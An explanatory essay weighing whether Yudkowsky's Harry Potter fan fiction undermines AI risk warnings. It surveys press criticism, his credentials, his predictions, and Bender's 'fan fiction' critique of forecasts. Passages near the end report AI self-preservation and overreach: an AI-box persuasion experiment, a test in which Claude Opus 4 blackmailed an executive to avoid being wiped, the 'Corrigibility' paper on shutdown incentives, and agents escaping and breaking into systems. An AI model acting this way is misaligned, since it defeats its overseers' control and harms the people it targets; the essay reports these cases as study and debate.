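# Harry Potter fan fiction as evidence against AI risk advocates

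## The fan fiction, its author and the people who warn about AI

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to warn that advanced artificial intelligence could kill everyone, also wrote *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality* (HPMOR), a very long and popular work of Harry Potter fan fiction. Critics of the AI warnings cite it as a sign that the warnings come from amateurs or from a fandom. According to the fan culture wiki Fanlore's entry *Eliezer Yudkowsky*, some people have wondered whether the story is "fic bait for a cult". Defenders answer that a story about wizards has no bearing on whether AI is dangerous, or that it was unusually good at drawing people into work on the problem.

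### The story

Yudkowsky published HPMOR in instalments on the free site FanFiction.Net from 28 February 2010 to 14 March 2015. It covers a single school year in 122 chapters and over 660,000 words, several times the length of an ordinary novel.

In J. K. Rowling's books, the orphaned Harry grows up with an aunt and uncle who despise him. In *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality* (HPMOR), his aunt Petunia has instead married an Oxford professor, and the couple raise him in a house full of books and teach him science and mathematics. When he learns that he is a wizard, he arrives at Hogwarts, the school of magic, wanting to know how any of it could work. Yudkowsky's summary describes him as "armed with Enlightenment ideals and the experimental spirit".

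The opening chapters give a fair idea of how the teaching works. A letter arrives offering Harry a place at Hogwarts. Petunia, whose late sister was a witch, believes it. Her husband Michael, a biochemist, thinks magic is absurd and explains how conjurors fool people. In *Chapter 1* Harry tells them they don't need to fight about it, because a Hogwarts teacher can come and show them. When Professor McGonagall arrives in the next chapter, he makes her wait until both parents have agreed what each result would prove. If Michael rises into the air without wires, he may not call it a trick afterwards, and if he would want a different test he has to say so now. If nothing happens, Petunia must admit she was wrong, without claiming that magic fails in front of sceptics. McGonagall then levitates Michael, who says "Huh" and asks her to put him down.

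An experiment settles a quarrel only when both sides have said beforehand which result would change their minds. Medical researchers follow the same principle when they register the aims of a trial before running it. The reader learns the principle by watching a family argument end, without Harry lecturing his parents on it.

Other scenes are based on published psychology research. In chapter 8, Harry gives Hermione Granger the numbers 2-4-6 and asks her to find the rule they follow by proposing her own triples and hearing whether each one fits. She tries only triples that match her guess, gets "yes" every time, and settles on the wrong rule. *Positive bias* (2014), a post on a blog about the science in the story, quotes Harry's explanation that people think up tests that could confirm an idea and neglect tests that could disprove it. In his essay *Positive Bias: Look Into the Dark*, Yudkowsky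 discussed the same task and complained that one can lecture people on the mistake for days and still see them make it.

In the larger plot, Harry investigates magic with Hermione and with Draco Malfoy, and comes under the influence of Professor Quirrell, the Defence teacher, whose body the dark wizard Voldemort secretly controls. Quirrell persuades him to help a prisoner escape from the wizards' jail. Later a troll kills Hermione and Harry vows to bring her back, which he eventually does with Voldemort's help. Voldemort has heard prophecies that Harry will endanger the world, so he forces Harry to swear a magically binding vow never to risk destroying it, then orders him killed anyway. Harry improvises an escape and defeats him. The book ends with Harry planning to use the Philosopher's Stone to restore people's health and youth.

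Readers have disagreed sharply about how good the fan fiction is. In The Washington Post in 2014, the legal scholar William Baude called it "the best Harry Potter book ever written". The pseudonymous critic su3su2u1 gave it 1.5 stars out of 5 in *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality full review*, but granted that some reworkings of Rowling's plot were clever.

### What the story has to do with AI

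There is no thinking machine in that plot. Yudkowsky says he deliberately kept his main subject out of the book. He said this most clearly at a party in Berkeley marking the story's end, transcribed in *HPMOR Q and A by Eliezer at Wrap Party in Berkeley*. A guest dressed as a witch asked whether Quirrell's scorn for reckless Muggle (non-magical) scientists reflected Yudkowsky's view of other AI researchers. Yudkowsky joked that this was unfair, since the world had at least a dozen safety-conscious AI researchers, then said that the obvious grievance for a character like Quirrell would be nuclear weapons. He quoted a saying that a fanatic "cannot change his mind, and will not change the subject", and said that since he did not intend to change his mind, he had at least tried to change the subject.

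He allowed some exceptions. The last chapters take an attitude to global catastrophes that he thinks any careful reasoner would arrive at. A couple of lines about Harry needing to do better also came from outside the story, and "one little thing" about a magic mirror "perhaps" did too. He attributed the rest to "convergent evolution", meaning that characters who think hard about threats to the world end up sounding like people who do so professionally.

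In Rowling's first book, the inscription on the mirror, read backwards, is "I show not your face but your heart's desire". In HPMOR's *Chapter 109*, it becomes "I show not your face but your coherent extrapolated volition". The last three words are the name of a goal that Yudkowsky (2004) proposed for a very powerful AI in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*. The AI would pursue what people would want under ideal conditions of knowledge and moral reflection, rather than whatever they happen to ask for.

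Quirrell then tells Harry a legend about the mirror's possible origin. Some citizens of Atlantis foresaw the end of their world and set out to build a device that could grant wishes with unlimited magic. The "vastly harder task" was to make the device avert the disasters any sane person would expect from it. Nearly everyone else in Atlantis found something more important to do. A handful of people kept working with little support, under conditions that were "pointlessly annoying", and the device was far from complete when Atlantis fell.

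It is hard to read this as anything but a portrait of AI safety research as Yudkowsky saw it, including the neglect and the office irritations. But if HPMOR is covert propaganda about AI, it contains very little propaganda. The portrait takes up only part of one conversation in chapter 109 of 122, and a reader who didn't know the phrase would miss the reference. Some readers did recognise it, and one joked at the time that the whole fan base had just gone to look it up.

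Yudkowsky's later remarks point the same way. In July 2025, two months before his book on AI came out, Gretta Duleba interviewed him at length about the story in *HPMOR: The (Probably) Untold Lore*. They discussed Hermione's teeth, the mechanics of time travel, the genetics of wizards and the difficulty of getting sensible characters into trouble. He described Harry as "me at age eighteen" with "all the brakes taken off". AI comes up only in Duleba's pleas to pre-order the book. The closest the discussion of the story comes to AI is his theory of its magic, in which magic repeatedly grows strong enough to threaten civilisation, someone casts a spell to limit it, and later generations find the loopholes. Anyone who knows his other work can see a parallel with AI, but Yudkowsky doesn't draw it, and he insists that the real explanation for the magic is that Rowling invented it for a children's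 book.

In a reply posted under *HPMOR: The (Probably) Untold Lore*, Yudkowsky traced the idea for the story to having read "a couple of million words of Harry Potter fanfiction", and said that its starting points came from wanting to do his own version of that, "rather than some grand scheme". An author's account of his own motives, given years later, is weak evidence, but this one fits the text.

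Yudkowsky wrote HPMOR partly to promote the reasoning skills he taught elsewhere. In the note at the head of *Chapter 1*, he directs readers to a website with fan art, translations, a guide to learning everything the main character knows, and "open job positions at a related nonprofit". A reader could therefore finish the novel without meeting an argument about AI and still be a few clicks away from the people making it. In the same note, Yudkowsky warns that the characters' views may not be his own and that not everything Harry does is wise, so critics who quote Harry can't assume he speaks for Yudkowsky.

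### The author and the groups around him

Yudkowsky, born in Chicago in 1979, is a self-taught researcher and writer. In 2000 he founded the Singularity Institute, which became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013. MIRI is a small nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that studies how to keep AI systems more capable than people from doing catastrophic harm.

Yudkowsky launched LessWrong in 2009 as a forum for discussing how to reason better. Its founding texts are his essays, which regulars call "the Sequences", on cognitive biases and Bayesian inference, the mathematics of revising a belief as evidence comes in. The rationalist community is the network of people that grew up around the essays and the forum. Many of its members worry about AI, though plenty joined because they were interested in reasoning. The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), founded in 2012, came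 out of this community and runs courses in reasoning skills. Yudkowsky used HPMOR to ask for donations to it.

Effective altruism (EA) is a separate movement whose members look for ways to do the most good with a given amount of money or effort. It has become a large funder of AI safety work. The two communities overlap, and they overlapped more in the early years. In a 2014 survey of effective altruists, 31% had first heard of the movement through LessWrong, compared with 8.2% in 2020.

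"AI risk advocates" is a wider term than any of these. It covers everyone who argues publicly that advanced AI could cause human extinction or something comparably bad. That includes academics whose standing doesn't come from a forum or a novel, such as Stuart Russell, co-author of a standard university textbook on AI. An objection to HPMOR's author therefore doesn't automatically apply to them. How far it applies depends partly on how the warnings and the story are connected, so the order of events matters.

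### The argument before the story

The idea that machines might become intelligent enough to escape human control is older than Yudkowsky. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good defined an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that far surpasses every human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so it could design a better machine, which could then design a better one still. Good called this an intelligence explosion.

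Yudkowsky's contribution was to press the question of what such a machine would be trying to do. He called a system with the right aims "Friendly AI". He described *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, whose contents he dates to May 2004, as an update to an existing theory.

Four years later Oxford University Press published *Global Catastrophic Risks*, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom edited with Milan Ćirković. Yudkowsky wrote two of its chapters, one on the biases that distort people's judgement of large risks and the other, "Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk", on AI. In the AI chapter, Yudkowsky argued that designers should build in the desire not to harm humans from the start, while recognising that their designs may contain mistakes and that the system will change as it learns. Yudkowsky also warned against measuring machines on a human scale. Yudkowsky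 wrote that people think of the village idiot and Einstein as the two ends of intelligence, when they are almost the same point on a scale of all possible minds, and that an AI could pass from below one to above the other with very little warning.

Russell and his co-author Peter Norvig discussed that chapter in the 2009 edition of their textbook, *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*. They described Yudkowsky's proposal about design and raised an objection to the intelligence explosion. Complexity theory, the study of how much computation a problem requires, implies limits on what any problem-solver can do efficiently, and if those limits are strict enough, the explosion may never happen. Two leading computer scientists had therefore engaged with the argument on its merits before the Harry Potter fan fiction appeared.

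| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1965 | I. J. Good describes the intelligence explosion |
| 2000 | Yudkowsky founds the Singularity Institute |
| May 2004 | Yudkowsky sets out coherent extrapolated volition |
| November 2006 | Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson begin writing the blog Overcoming Bias |
| 2008 | Yudkowsky's two chapters appear in *Global Catastrophic Risks* |
| February 2009 | Yudkowsky launches LessWrong |
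| 2009 | Russell and Norvig discuss his AI chapter in their textbook |
| **28 February 2010** | **The first chapter of HPMOR appears** |
| 2012 | CFAR begins work |
| 2013 | The Singularity Institute becomes MIRI |
| 2014 | Bostrom publishes *Superintelligence*, a book on AI risk that draws on Yudkowsky's work |
| **14 March 2015** | **The last chapter of HPMOR appears** |
| March 2023 | Time publishes Yudkowsky's essay calling for a halt to large AI training runs |
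| 16 September 2025 | Yudkowsky and Nate Soares publish *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* |

The institute was about ten years old when the first chapter was posted, which rules out the crudest version of the charge, that a fantasy writer and his fans talked themselves into a fear of AI. A subtler version could still be true, in which the argument came first but owes much of its following to the novel.

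The general public encountered Yudkowsky's case much later still. In his 2023 Time essay, he called for an indefinite worldwide moratorium on large training runs, the computing jobs that produce new AI models, and wrote that governments should be willing to "destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike" to enforce it. A reporter raised the essay at a White House press briefing. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which he wrote with his MIRI colleague Soares, made the New York Times bestseller list in 2025, a decade after he finished HPMOR.

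## The charge that AI risk is the work of an amateur

Journalists introducing Yudkowsky to new readers often mention his Harry Potter story in the line or two they have for biography. That's fair, since it is among his best-known works. But some writers go further and offer it as a reason to think less of his warnings.

### The story in the press, 2023 to 2026

In March 2023, the month of Yudkowsky's Time essay, Bloomberg Businessweek ran a long report on the people in Silicon Valley who fear AI. *Silicon Valley's OBSESSION with the AI APOCALYPSE* (Huet, 2023) begins with Sonia Joseph, who discovered HPMOR at 14 and read it four times in her teens. Huet describes the story neutrally, as "a mega-popular piece of fan fiction", but her article uses a teenager's favourite book to introduce a subculture with "zealotry—and alleged abuse".

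Hostile writers didn't need the story to attack Yudkowsky. A month later, in Techdirt's *The AI Doomers' Playbook*, Nirit Weiss-Blatt accused him of making a career out of panic. Her checklist for spotting an "AI doomer" lists too much science fiction as a sign, but she never mentions Harry Potter. Her readers did in the comments, where one had assumed that Yudkowsky disappeared "around 2015 after HPMOR concluded".

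Most of the other examples come from the second half of 2025, around the publication of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In *The AI apocalypse is the least of our worries* (Spectator, 16 August), Poole (2025) introduces Yudkowsky as "a combative autodidact and the author of Harry Potter fan-fiction", and gives him no other credentials. In the next paragraph Poole says that everyone who talks about superintelligence is "just guessing", and soon afterwards that the whole movement is "probably" an apocalypse cult. Poole never argues from the fan fiction to the guessing, but a reader who knows only those two things about Yudkowsky will make the connection.

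Two months later the same magazine reviewed the book itself. In *The end is nigh*, James Ball (2025) wrote of "Harry Potter fanfiction – yes, really", inviting readers to find it absurd. He also traced the parables that open Yudkowsky and Soares's chapters to Yudkowsky's "roots as a fan-fiction writer", and found them about as deep as a school play on road safety. His main objection, which doesn't depend on Yudkowsky's fiction, is that the book skips over how anyone would get from today's AI to a version that could kill everyone, and why every safeguard would fail.

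Sympathetic articles can mention the fan fiction too. The Spectator's *Why we must pull the plug on superintelligence* (World edition, 29 September) brings it up along with Yudkowsky's glittering gold top hat, reports that critics see "a California geek-cult of the apocalypse", and then calls the book important. McLauchlan (2025), in *Book of the Day* in New Zealand's Listener on 21 October, described "a 2000-page fan-fiction serial", then discussed the argument and objections to it. He ended by asking how many chances people want to take with the future of the species.

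The New Statesman took the charge furthest, in *The guru of the AI apocalypse* (Watkins, 2025), published on 28 October. Watkins gives the story's length as 661,619 words and sums up its plot as Harry defeating Voldemort "with facts and logic". He then cites a later work that Yudkowsky himself describes as a "1.8M-word BDSM decision theory D&D fic". Watkins grants that Yudkowsky writes about the most serious of subjects. Yudkowsky "is not, however, a serious person", he argues, and treating him as one is bad for everybody.

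The fiction is only part of the case for that verdict. Watkins thinks Yudkowsky has been writing about death all along. He quotes Yudkowsky's eulogy for his brother Yehuda, who died in 2004 aged 19, and compares him unfavourably with the mystic Simone Weil, who taught that people should accept death. All of this could be true of Yudkowsky, and AI could still be as dangerous as he says. Watkins more or less admits this near the end, where he writes, "I can't tell you if AI will one day kill us all". Yudkowsky's institute also predates the LessWrong forum by nine years, but Watkins says he launched LessWrong and then gathered the collaborators for the institute. This error supports the charge by making the institute look like a blogger's sideline.

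That same autumn the magazine Arc published *Move Fast and Kill All Humans*, a review by Konstantinou subtitled "AI doomerism as fan fiction". Konstantinou, who teaches English at the University of Maryland, notes that Yudkowsky had "no degrees or official pedigree". He also quotes an old LessWrong comment by the blogger Scott Alexander, who joked that humanity's future was "in the hands of a guy who writes crossover fan-fiction". Still, Konstantinou writes that "discounting them would be a mistake" and argues with the book at length.

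One of Konstantinou's objections concerns the claim that an AI with almost any goal would try to gain power, since power helps with most goals. He thinks the book treats an AI that wants some power as if it wanted all of it. "My desire to cross the street does not compel me to conquer the city," he writes. He uses fan fiction as a metaphor for the way the heads of AI companies now justify their work in a vocabulary that Yudkowsky helped to popularise. Konstantinou makes more of the fan fiction label than the other reviewers do, but he is also among those who take Yudkowsky most seriously.

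By the autumn of 2026, writers were citing the story in arguments about whom the public should trust. On 16 September, Duncan (2026) included a section called "The gospel according to Harry Potter" in *Sex, AI, and the Apocalypse*, a history of the rationalist community, on the grounds that the community's alumni were now "asking for the public trust on AI". On 23 October, in *AI Safety Is Mostly A Sex Cult In Berkeley, California*, Gyges (2026) reduced the origins of AI safety to "a sex cult started by a fan fiction author" and concluded that such people shouldn't make policy.

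None of the reviewers explains why a man who writes Harry Potter fan fiction should be wrong about AI. There is a reasonable way to fill in the missing steps.

### Judging a warning you can't check

Most people can't check the technical argument for AI risk. One claim is that an AI trained to be helpful might develop entirely different goals once it was powerful enough. Testing that claim requires detailed knowledge of how training shapes these systems, and people who have that knowledge disagree. Sensible outsiders therefore judge the advocate as they would a surgeon or a structural engineer. They ask whether the advocate trained in the subject, whether independent experts have checked the work, and how earlier predictions turned out.

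At first glance, Yudkowsky does badly on all of these. He had no formal training, he published most of his work on websites he helped to run, and he became known for a free Harry Potter fan fiction novel. This can reasonably worry even people who see nothing shameful in fan fiction. He asks governments to risk war over his conclusions, so the public can reasonably want more from him than a large readership. James Ball makes a related complaint about the book on AI risk that Yudkowsky co-wrote, saying that its authors often admit to stepping outside their expertise but still make "huge, confident recommendations".

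*If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, a review in the magazine The Argument, makes the obvious reply that with a claim this grave, "the only question that matters" is whether it is correct. That rule is hard to fault for reviewers, but it doesn't help a reader who can't work out the answer and has to decide whom to believe.

In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, published in Prospect on 7 October 2026, the science writer Philip Ball wrote that warnings about AI had met with "remarkably—I would say dismayingly—little interrogation of their provenance". He said people assumed that those who make the technology must know best. A month earlier Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, had resigned from Anthropic, saying that it and his previous employer, OpenAI, were "gambling with our lives". Another Anthropic researcher, Evan Hubinger, backed him and put the chance of AI wiping out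 humanity within a decade above 10%.

The amateur charge is aimed at outsiders, while Philip Ball's complaint is about insiders such as Coxon, who had spent three years training large models at the two companies. If an outsider's warning counts for little because he lacks training, and an insider's because he has absorbed his industry's myths, it is hard to see whose warning would count. Ball sees the difficulty in the case of Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for his work on AI and left Google in 2023 to speak freely about its dangers. Hinton called Hubinger's figure "not unreasonable". Ball answers in Prospect that the problem is the framing, which the industry has been allowed to set, and that arguing over probabilities misses the point.

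Outsiders who go by credentials will find that credentialed people disagree widely. The Spectator's World edition asked two professors about the scenario in Yudkowsky's book. Rod Brooks of MIT, who has built robots for decades, said it was "crap" and that people like Yudkowsky and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, were "just making shit up". Scott Aaronson of the University of Texas at Austin put the chance of AI killing everyone at "2 percent or higher" and agreed with much of the regulation and testing that Yudkowsky's side wants. Hinton puts the risk at one in ten or more.

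Konstantinou reports that Yudkowsky's own figure is 99.5%. Deferring to experts gives a reader good reason to doubt that number, but no reason to think an amateur made up the danger.

### Checking the science in the story

A critic could make the charge more precise by treating HPMOR as a sample of Yudkowsky's work. If he is careless with science that outsiders can look up, they have some reason to distrust his claims about science they can't check. su3su2u1, who once taught undergraduates, makes a similar argument in a review of the story. He says most of its science is wrong and suggests that when Yudkowsky dabbles in unfamiliar subjects "he ends up giving actual subject matter experts a headache".

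The passage that annoyed su3su2u1 most is in chapter 2. Professor McGonagall levitates Harry's father and then turns into a small cat. Harry protests that she has violated conservation of energy, which he says is "implied by the form of the quantum Hamiltonian". Rejecting it, he says, "destroys unitarity and then you get FTL [faster-than-light] signalling".

On the main point su3su2u1 is right. The Hamiltonian, written H, is the mathematical expression for a system's total energy, and it also determines how the system changes over time. Unitarity is the requirement that the probabilities of all the possible outcomes always add up to 1. It holds as long as H has a certain mathematical property (physicists call it being Hermitian), even if H itself varies from moment to moment. Conservation of energy needs something extra, which is that H doesn't vary. In symbols, the average energy changes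 at the rate

d⟨H⟩/dt = ⟨∂H/∂t⟩

and the right-hand side is zero when H stays fixed. For an atom in an oscillating laser beam, H does not stay fixed. The atom gains and loses energy while its probabilities go on adding up to 1. One can therefore give up conservation of energy and keep unitarity, and Harry's chain of reasoning breaks at its second link. As su3su2u1 explains, the deeper source of the law is a theorem by Emmy Noether, which derives it from the fact that the laws of physics are the same tomorrow as they were yesterday.

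su3su2u1 also objects that Harry took the levitation calmly, although it had already broken the same law. This complaint is weaker, because Harry is right to find the transformation into a cat more alarming. Lifting an 80-kilogram man by a metre takes about 800 joules, a fifth of a food calorie, which a witch might be drawing from anywhere. If a 60-kilogram woman becomes a 4-kilogram cat, 56 kilograms of matter disappear. By E = mc², that is about 5 × 10¹⁸ joules, more than twenty times the energy of the largest nuclear bomb ever tested.

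In chapter 3 McGonagall tells Harry that other countries failed to help Britain against Voldemort, and he attributes this to the bystander effect, the finding that people are less likely to help in an emergency when others are present. su3su2u1 reasonably asks whether a result about individuals applies to countries, and Harry does stretch the term. A stranger in a crowd has seconds to react and takes cues from the people around him, while a government has advisers and months to think. Governments may well hold back in the hope that another country will act, but economists explain that as free riding, which doesn't depend on anyone misreading the situation.

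The next two chapters fare better. In chapter 4 Harry notices that wizards exchange gold and silver coins at a rate that doesn't match the price of the metals in the ordinary world. He could buy silver with gold outside, have the goblins' bank turn it into coins for a fee of about 5%, change those for gold coins and start again with more gold than he had. The scheme works whenever the gap between the two rates is bigger than the fee. The reviewer, su3su2u1, doesn't dispute this, but complains that Yudkowsky made the wizards' economy foolish to give his hero an easy win. In chapter 5 the reviewer even finds "a decent description of the fundamental attribution error", the habit of blaming someone's character for behaviour that their circumstances explain.

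The opening chapters contain one real blunder, one stretched term and two sound lessons. That's a poor record for a book meant to teach, though well short of "most of it wrong". Some of the mistakes may be deliberate, since Harry is eleven and Yudkowsky warned readers not to take the character as a guide. su3su2u1 considers this possibility but calls it terrible teaching either way, because someone who came to learn can't tell which errors are the author's.

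The cat scene gives the critics some support. Harry uses the grandest technical vocabulary available with total confidence and gets it slightly wrong, and critics suspect Yudkowsky of doing the same when he writes about AI. A physics mistake in a comic scene can't show that he does. The evidence would have to come from his published work on AI and specialists' assessments of it.

### Schooling, publications and influence

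The critics are right about Yudkowsky's schooling. He left after eighth grade because of ill health and did not attend high school or college. *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*, a post on Scientific American's former blog network, counts him among "smart people who believe things I find preposterous", but also calls him "a stubbornly original theorist of intelligence".

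His publication list is short and unusual. Its eight main items, from 2007 to 2015, are chapters in edited volumes and papers for conferences and workshops. None is a journal article. Academic publishers, including Oxford, Cambridge and Springer, published the volumes, and he wrote one chapter, on the ethics of AI, with Nick Bostrom. Editors vet such chapters, but usually less strictly than a good journal's referees. su3su2u1 jeered that in more than a decade MIRI had published fewer peer-reviewed papers than the average physics student does during graduate school. The review gives no count, though the complaint is easy to understand.

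One of the technical workshop papers, from 2014, is about the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players does better by betraying the other, although both would be better off if they both cooperated. Yudkowsky and five co-authors studied computer programs that play the game after reading each other's code. They showed that a program can cooperate with a copy of itself, without being open to exploitation, if it cooperates only when it can prove that its opponent will too. The result relies on a theorem in mathematical logic. One of the co-authors, Paul Christiano, went on to pioneer the training of AI from human feedback.

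The other paper, "Corrigibility", appeared in 2015 with Soares as its first author. It asks how to design an AI that lets people switch it off. If being switched off counts as a loss for the AI, it has a reason to prevent the shutdown, but if the designers reward it for being switched off, it has a reason to provoke them into doing so. The paper examined several ways of balancing these incentives and found that none fully worked. It would be odd for a propagandist to publish that result. The paper's title has since become a standard term in AI safety research.

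Specialists did read Yudkowsky. Russell and Norvig's textbook and Bostrom's *Superintelligence* both cite him. These citations don't amount to broad acceptance, but few amateurs in any science get as much attention from specialists.

Yudkowsky's influence on the people who build AI is easier to show. According to Konstantinou, Shane Legg first took superintelligence seriously after hearing Yudkowsky give a talk. Legg later co-founded DeepMind, now Google's AI laboratory. At a cocktail party in 2010, Yudkowsky introduced Legg and his co-founder Demis Hassabis to the investor Peter Thiel, who then put $2.25 million into DeepMind. James Ball reports that Altman has called Yudkowsky "critical in the decision" to start OpenAI.

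Influence of this kind doesn't prove expertise, since investors and founders can fall for a bad idea as easily as anyone. It is also awkward for Yudkowsky, who wants AI development stopped. Altman once remarked that Yudkowsky had done more than anyone else to speed up the arrival of human-level AI.

### Predictions

Yudkowsky's clearest failures are his earliest. When he founded his institute, he wanted to build superintelligence as fast as possible, partly because he was convinced that self-replicating nanotechnology would otherwise destroy the world. No such technology has appeared. He also backed the wrong method. Watkins recounts that the institute planned to start with a programming language of Yudkowsky's own, whereas today's systems came from training enormous neural networks on data. He also reversed himself on the most important question. In 1998 he declared that "My first allegiance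 is to the Singularity, not humanity", the Singularity being the moment when machine intelligence outruns human understanding. A few years later he had decided that a superintelligence would, by default, kill everyone.

He was in his late teens or early twenties throughout, and a change of mind can count in someone's favour. Still, he seems to have been very sure of himself before and after it.

*On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, used examples from Yudkowsky's record to question how far people should rely on him. Its author later wrote that the central thesis was "importantly under-supported" and that the post should have explained how the examples were chosen. The choice of examples matters a good deal, because anyone who has made public predictions for twenty-five years can be made to look foolish or prophetic by a selective list.

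But Yudkowsky also got some things right. In 2002 he ran an experiment on whether people could keep a dangerous AI locked up. A person playing the AI had two hours to persuade a human gatekeeper over a chat program to let it out, with nothing of value to offer. At least two gatekeepers gave in. The Spectator's World edition describes a test more than twenty years later in which Claude Opus 4 tried to blackmail an executive. The testers had given the model access to a mock email system, planted evidence that the executive was having an affair, and told the model that they would wipe its servers at 5 p.m.

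By 2026 the incidents were no longer staged. In a post marking a year since the book came out, Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026) list AI agents at OpenAI that escaped onto the internet and, in July, broke into other companies' systems. In a similar incident, an Anthropic model manipulated people. The three have good reason to choose events that support the book, but these events happened, and Yudkowsky had been warning about events of this kind long before anyone could build such a system. The incidents don't answer Konstantinou's objection about crossing the street, because an AI that cheats, escapes or resists being switched off is seeking some power, while the book's conclusion requires an AI that would take all of it.

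The record gives that conclusion the least support. TIME (2023) reports that Yudkowsky put humanity's chances of survival at 0% in April 2022. Pessimists Archive's *Is AI Fear this Century's Overpopulation Scare?* compares him with Paul Ehrlich, the biologist whose forecasts of mass famine in the 1970s failed and who has conceded only that he got the dates wrong. The newsletter asks by what year Yudkowsky would admit he was mistaken if the world is still here, and predicts that he never will. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025) makes a similar complaint in its title, but it responds to his book and does not discuss his biography.

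Yudkowsky says that humanity will probably end soon, but he has given no date. His forecast can therefore remain unresolved for as long as humanity survives, so anyone who wants to judge him by results can use only his smaller predictions.

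## The charge that AI risk advocates are a fandom

Many people with better credentials than Yudkowsky share his worry. Some critics respond that the people who warn about AI belong to a group that has read the same books, tells the same jokes, imagines the same future and treats its members' agreement with one another as evidence.

HPMOR is one of the books in question, and it does have a fandom in the ordinary sense. Gretta Duleba interviewed Yudkowsky about it in 2025 because he kept telling her things about the characters that she thought his fans would enjoy. She warned newcomers that "very little of it will make sense" to them. Star Trek fans discuss their characters in the same way without harming anyone, but the critics complain that AI risk advocates treat forecasts this way too.

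### Forecasts as fan fiction

The linguist Emily Bender set out the charge with some care in *AI Doomerist Fandoms and Why We Call it Fan Fiction* (2025). She co-hosts *Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000*, a podcast that critiques inflated claims about AI, and had made a habit of calling certain warnings "bad fan fiction" on air.

Fan fiction borrows a world and characters that its readers already know and care about, so the writer can concentrate on one part of the story and leave the rest unexplained. Other people may get lost, but the story isn't written for them. Bender thinks two documents about AI work like this. One is "AI 2027", a scenario that a small forecasting group called the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. The other is a Google DeepMind paper on "dangerous capabilities". In both, she recognised "familiar beats" from a world that Nick Bostrom and like-minded writers had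 already built. She calls these writers "TESCREAL-ists", after an acronym for seven overlapping movements that include transhumanism, rationalism and effective altruism. In her view, "AI 2027" holds together only for readers who already know that world and its logic.

Bender has nothing against fan fiction, which she says can be "well-crafted and joyful". She objects to people presenting it as original and as fact, especially when they hope to influence policymakers. By the end of the post, she drops the word "bad" in favor of "dishonest or disguised fan fiction", because someone outside the fandom can't judge the quality of its stories. She is using fan fiction as a metaphor for forecasts. She doesn't mention HPMOR, Yudkowsky's Harry Potter fan fiction, and her argument doesn't depend on it.

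The metaphor fits some parts of "AI 2027" better than others. In *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, the psychologist Steven Pinker (2026) quotes from the bleaker of its two endings. In it, a superintelligent AI oversees the end of poverty and cures for most diseases. It covers the prairies with factories and solar panels, then in mid-2030 decides that people are in the way and kills nearly all of them with biological weapons. A reader new to the subject will wonder why a machine that has just ended poverty would do that. The usual answer, that an AI with almost any goal would eventually find people an obstacle, comes from years of earlier writing by Bostrom, Yudkowsky and others. Anyone who rejects that answer will find the ending arbitrary, as Bender's account predicts.

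The earlier parts of "AI 2027" are less like this. They project trends in computing power and in what AI can do, using calculations that were published separately, and people can dispute those without knowing any lore. The scenario also gives dates, which Yudkowsky has avoided doing. Pinker thinks little of it, but he reads it as a forecast that will turn out right or wrong, and nobody reads fan fiction that way. In late November 2026 he pointed out that its "modal (most likely) year" was about six weeks away. He makes 2027 sound like the year of extinction, although the passage he quotes puts the killing three years later.

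The DeepMind paper is a harder case for Bender. It reports tests of whether Google's models could do things like hack into computers and manipulate people. Stories may well have suggested what to test for, but whether a model managed to break into a system doesn't depend on who wrote the stories. She could reply that only someone steeped in those stories would see the tests as steps towards a catastrophe, but that would only criticize the researchers' interpretation of the results.

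Bender's disclaimer about fan fiction separates her from critics who rely on the reader's contempt for it. Scholars of fandom have studied that contempt for decades. In *Textual Poachers* (1992), the media scholar Henry Jenkins described the stereotype of fans as immature people who can't tell fantasy from reality, and argued that it misrepresents them. Joli Jensen's essay "Fandom as Pathology", published the same year, argued that people tend to regard devotion to a pop star as a disorder and devotion to high culture as expertise. Few people would think less of an AI researcher for writing a sequel to *Hamlet*, but James Ball was counting on readers to look down on fan fiction when he wrote "yes, really" after "Harry Potter fanfiction".

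Pointing out the prejudice is a good answer to a sneer, but it doesn't answer Bender's argument. She could make the same argument without the words "fan fiction" by saying that some AI forecasters assume what they ought to prove.

### The chief executive who fell off a broomstick

Two years before Bender's post, a reporter found a more literal connection. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman and soon put Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming site Twitch, in charge. During the few days before Altman returned, 404 Media's *New OpenAI CEO Was a Character in a Harry Potter Fanfic* (2023) reported that Shear appears in HPMOR as a Gryffindor Quidditch player who "fell off a possibly malfunctioning broomstick during his second game".

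Shear's cameo in the book is very small. Yudkowsky gave cameos to readers if they or a friend had made fan art about the book, and Shear had called his a "birthday gift". He had read the instalments as they came out and reread the story in 2022. He had also said of Yudkowsky's argument that AI would kill everyone, "I buy the chain and the logic". The reporter concluded that Shear's selection "makes sense" in this light, given how many of OpenAI's board members feared an AI catastrophe.

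The cameo is decent evidence that Shear was part of the scene around the story, or at least had a friend who was. It also means he had known Yudkowsky's work for at least eight years when he took the job. It doesn't show why the board chose him, and 404 Media quotes nobody from the board on the subject.

Shear also had not simply adopted Yudkowsky's opinions. He put the chance of an AI catastrophe at between 5% and 50%, while Yudkowsky had put humanity's chance of survival at zero the year before. Altman, whom Shear replaced, had credited Yudkowsky with a part in OpenAI's founding, yet was building AI as fast as he could. Even if you knew that Yudkowsky had influenced someone at OpenAI, you could not have inferred which side of that week's dispute they were on.

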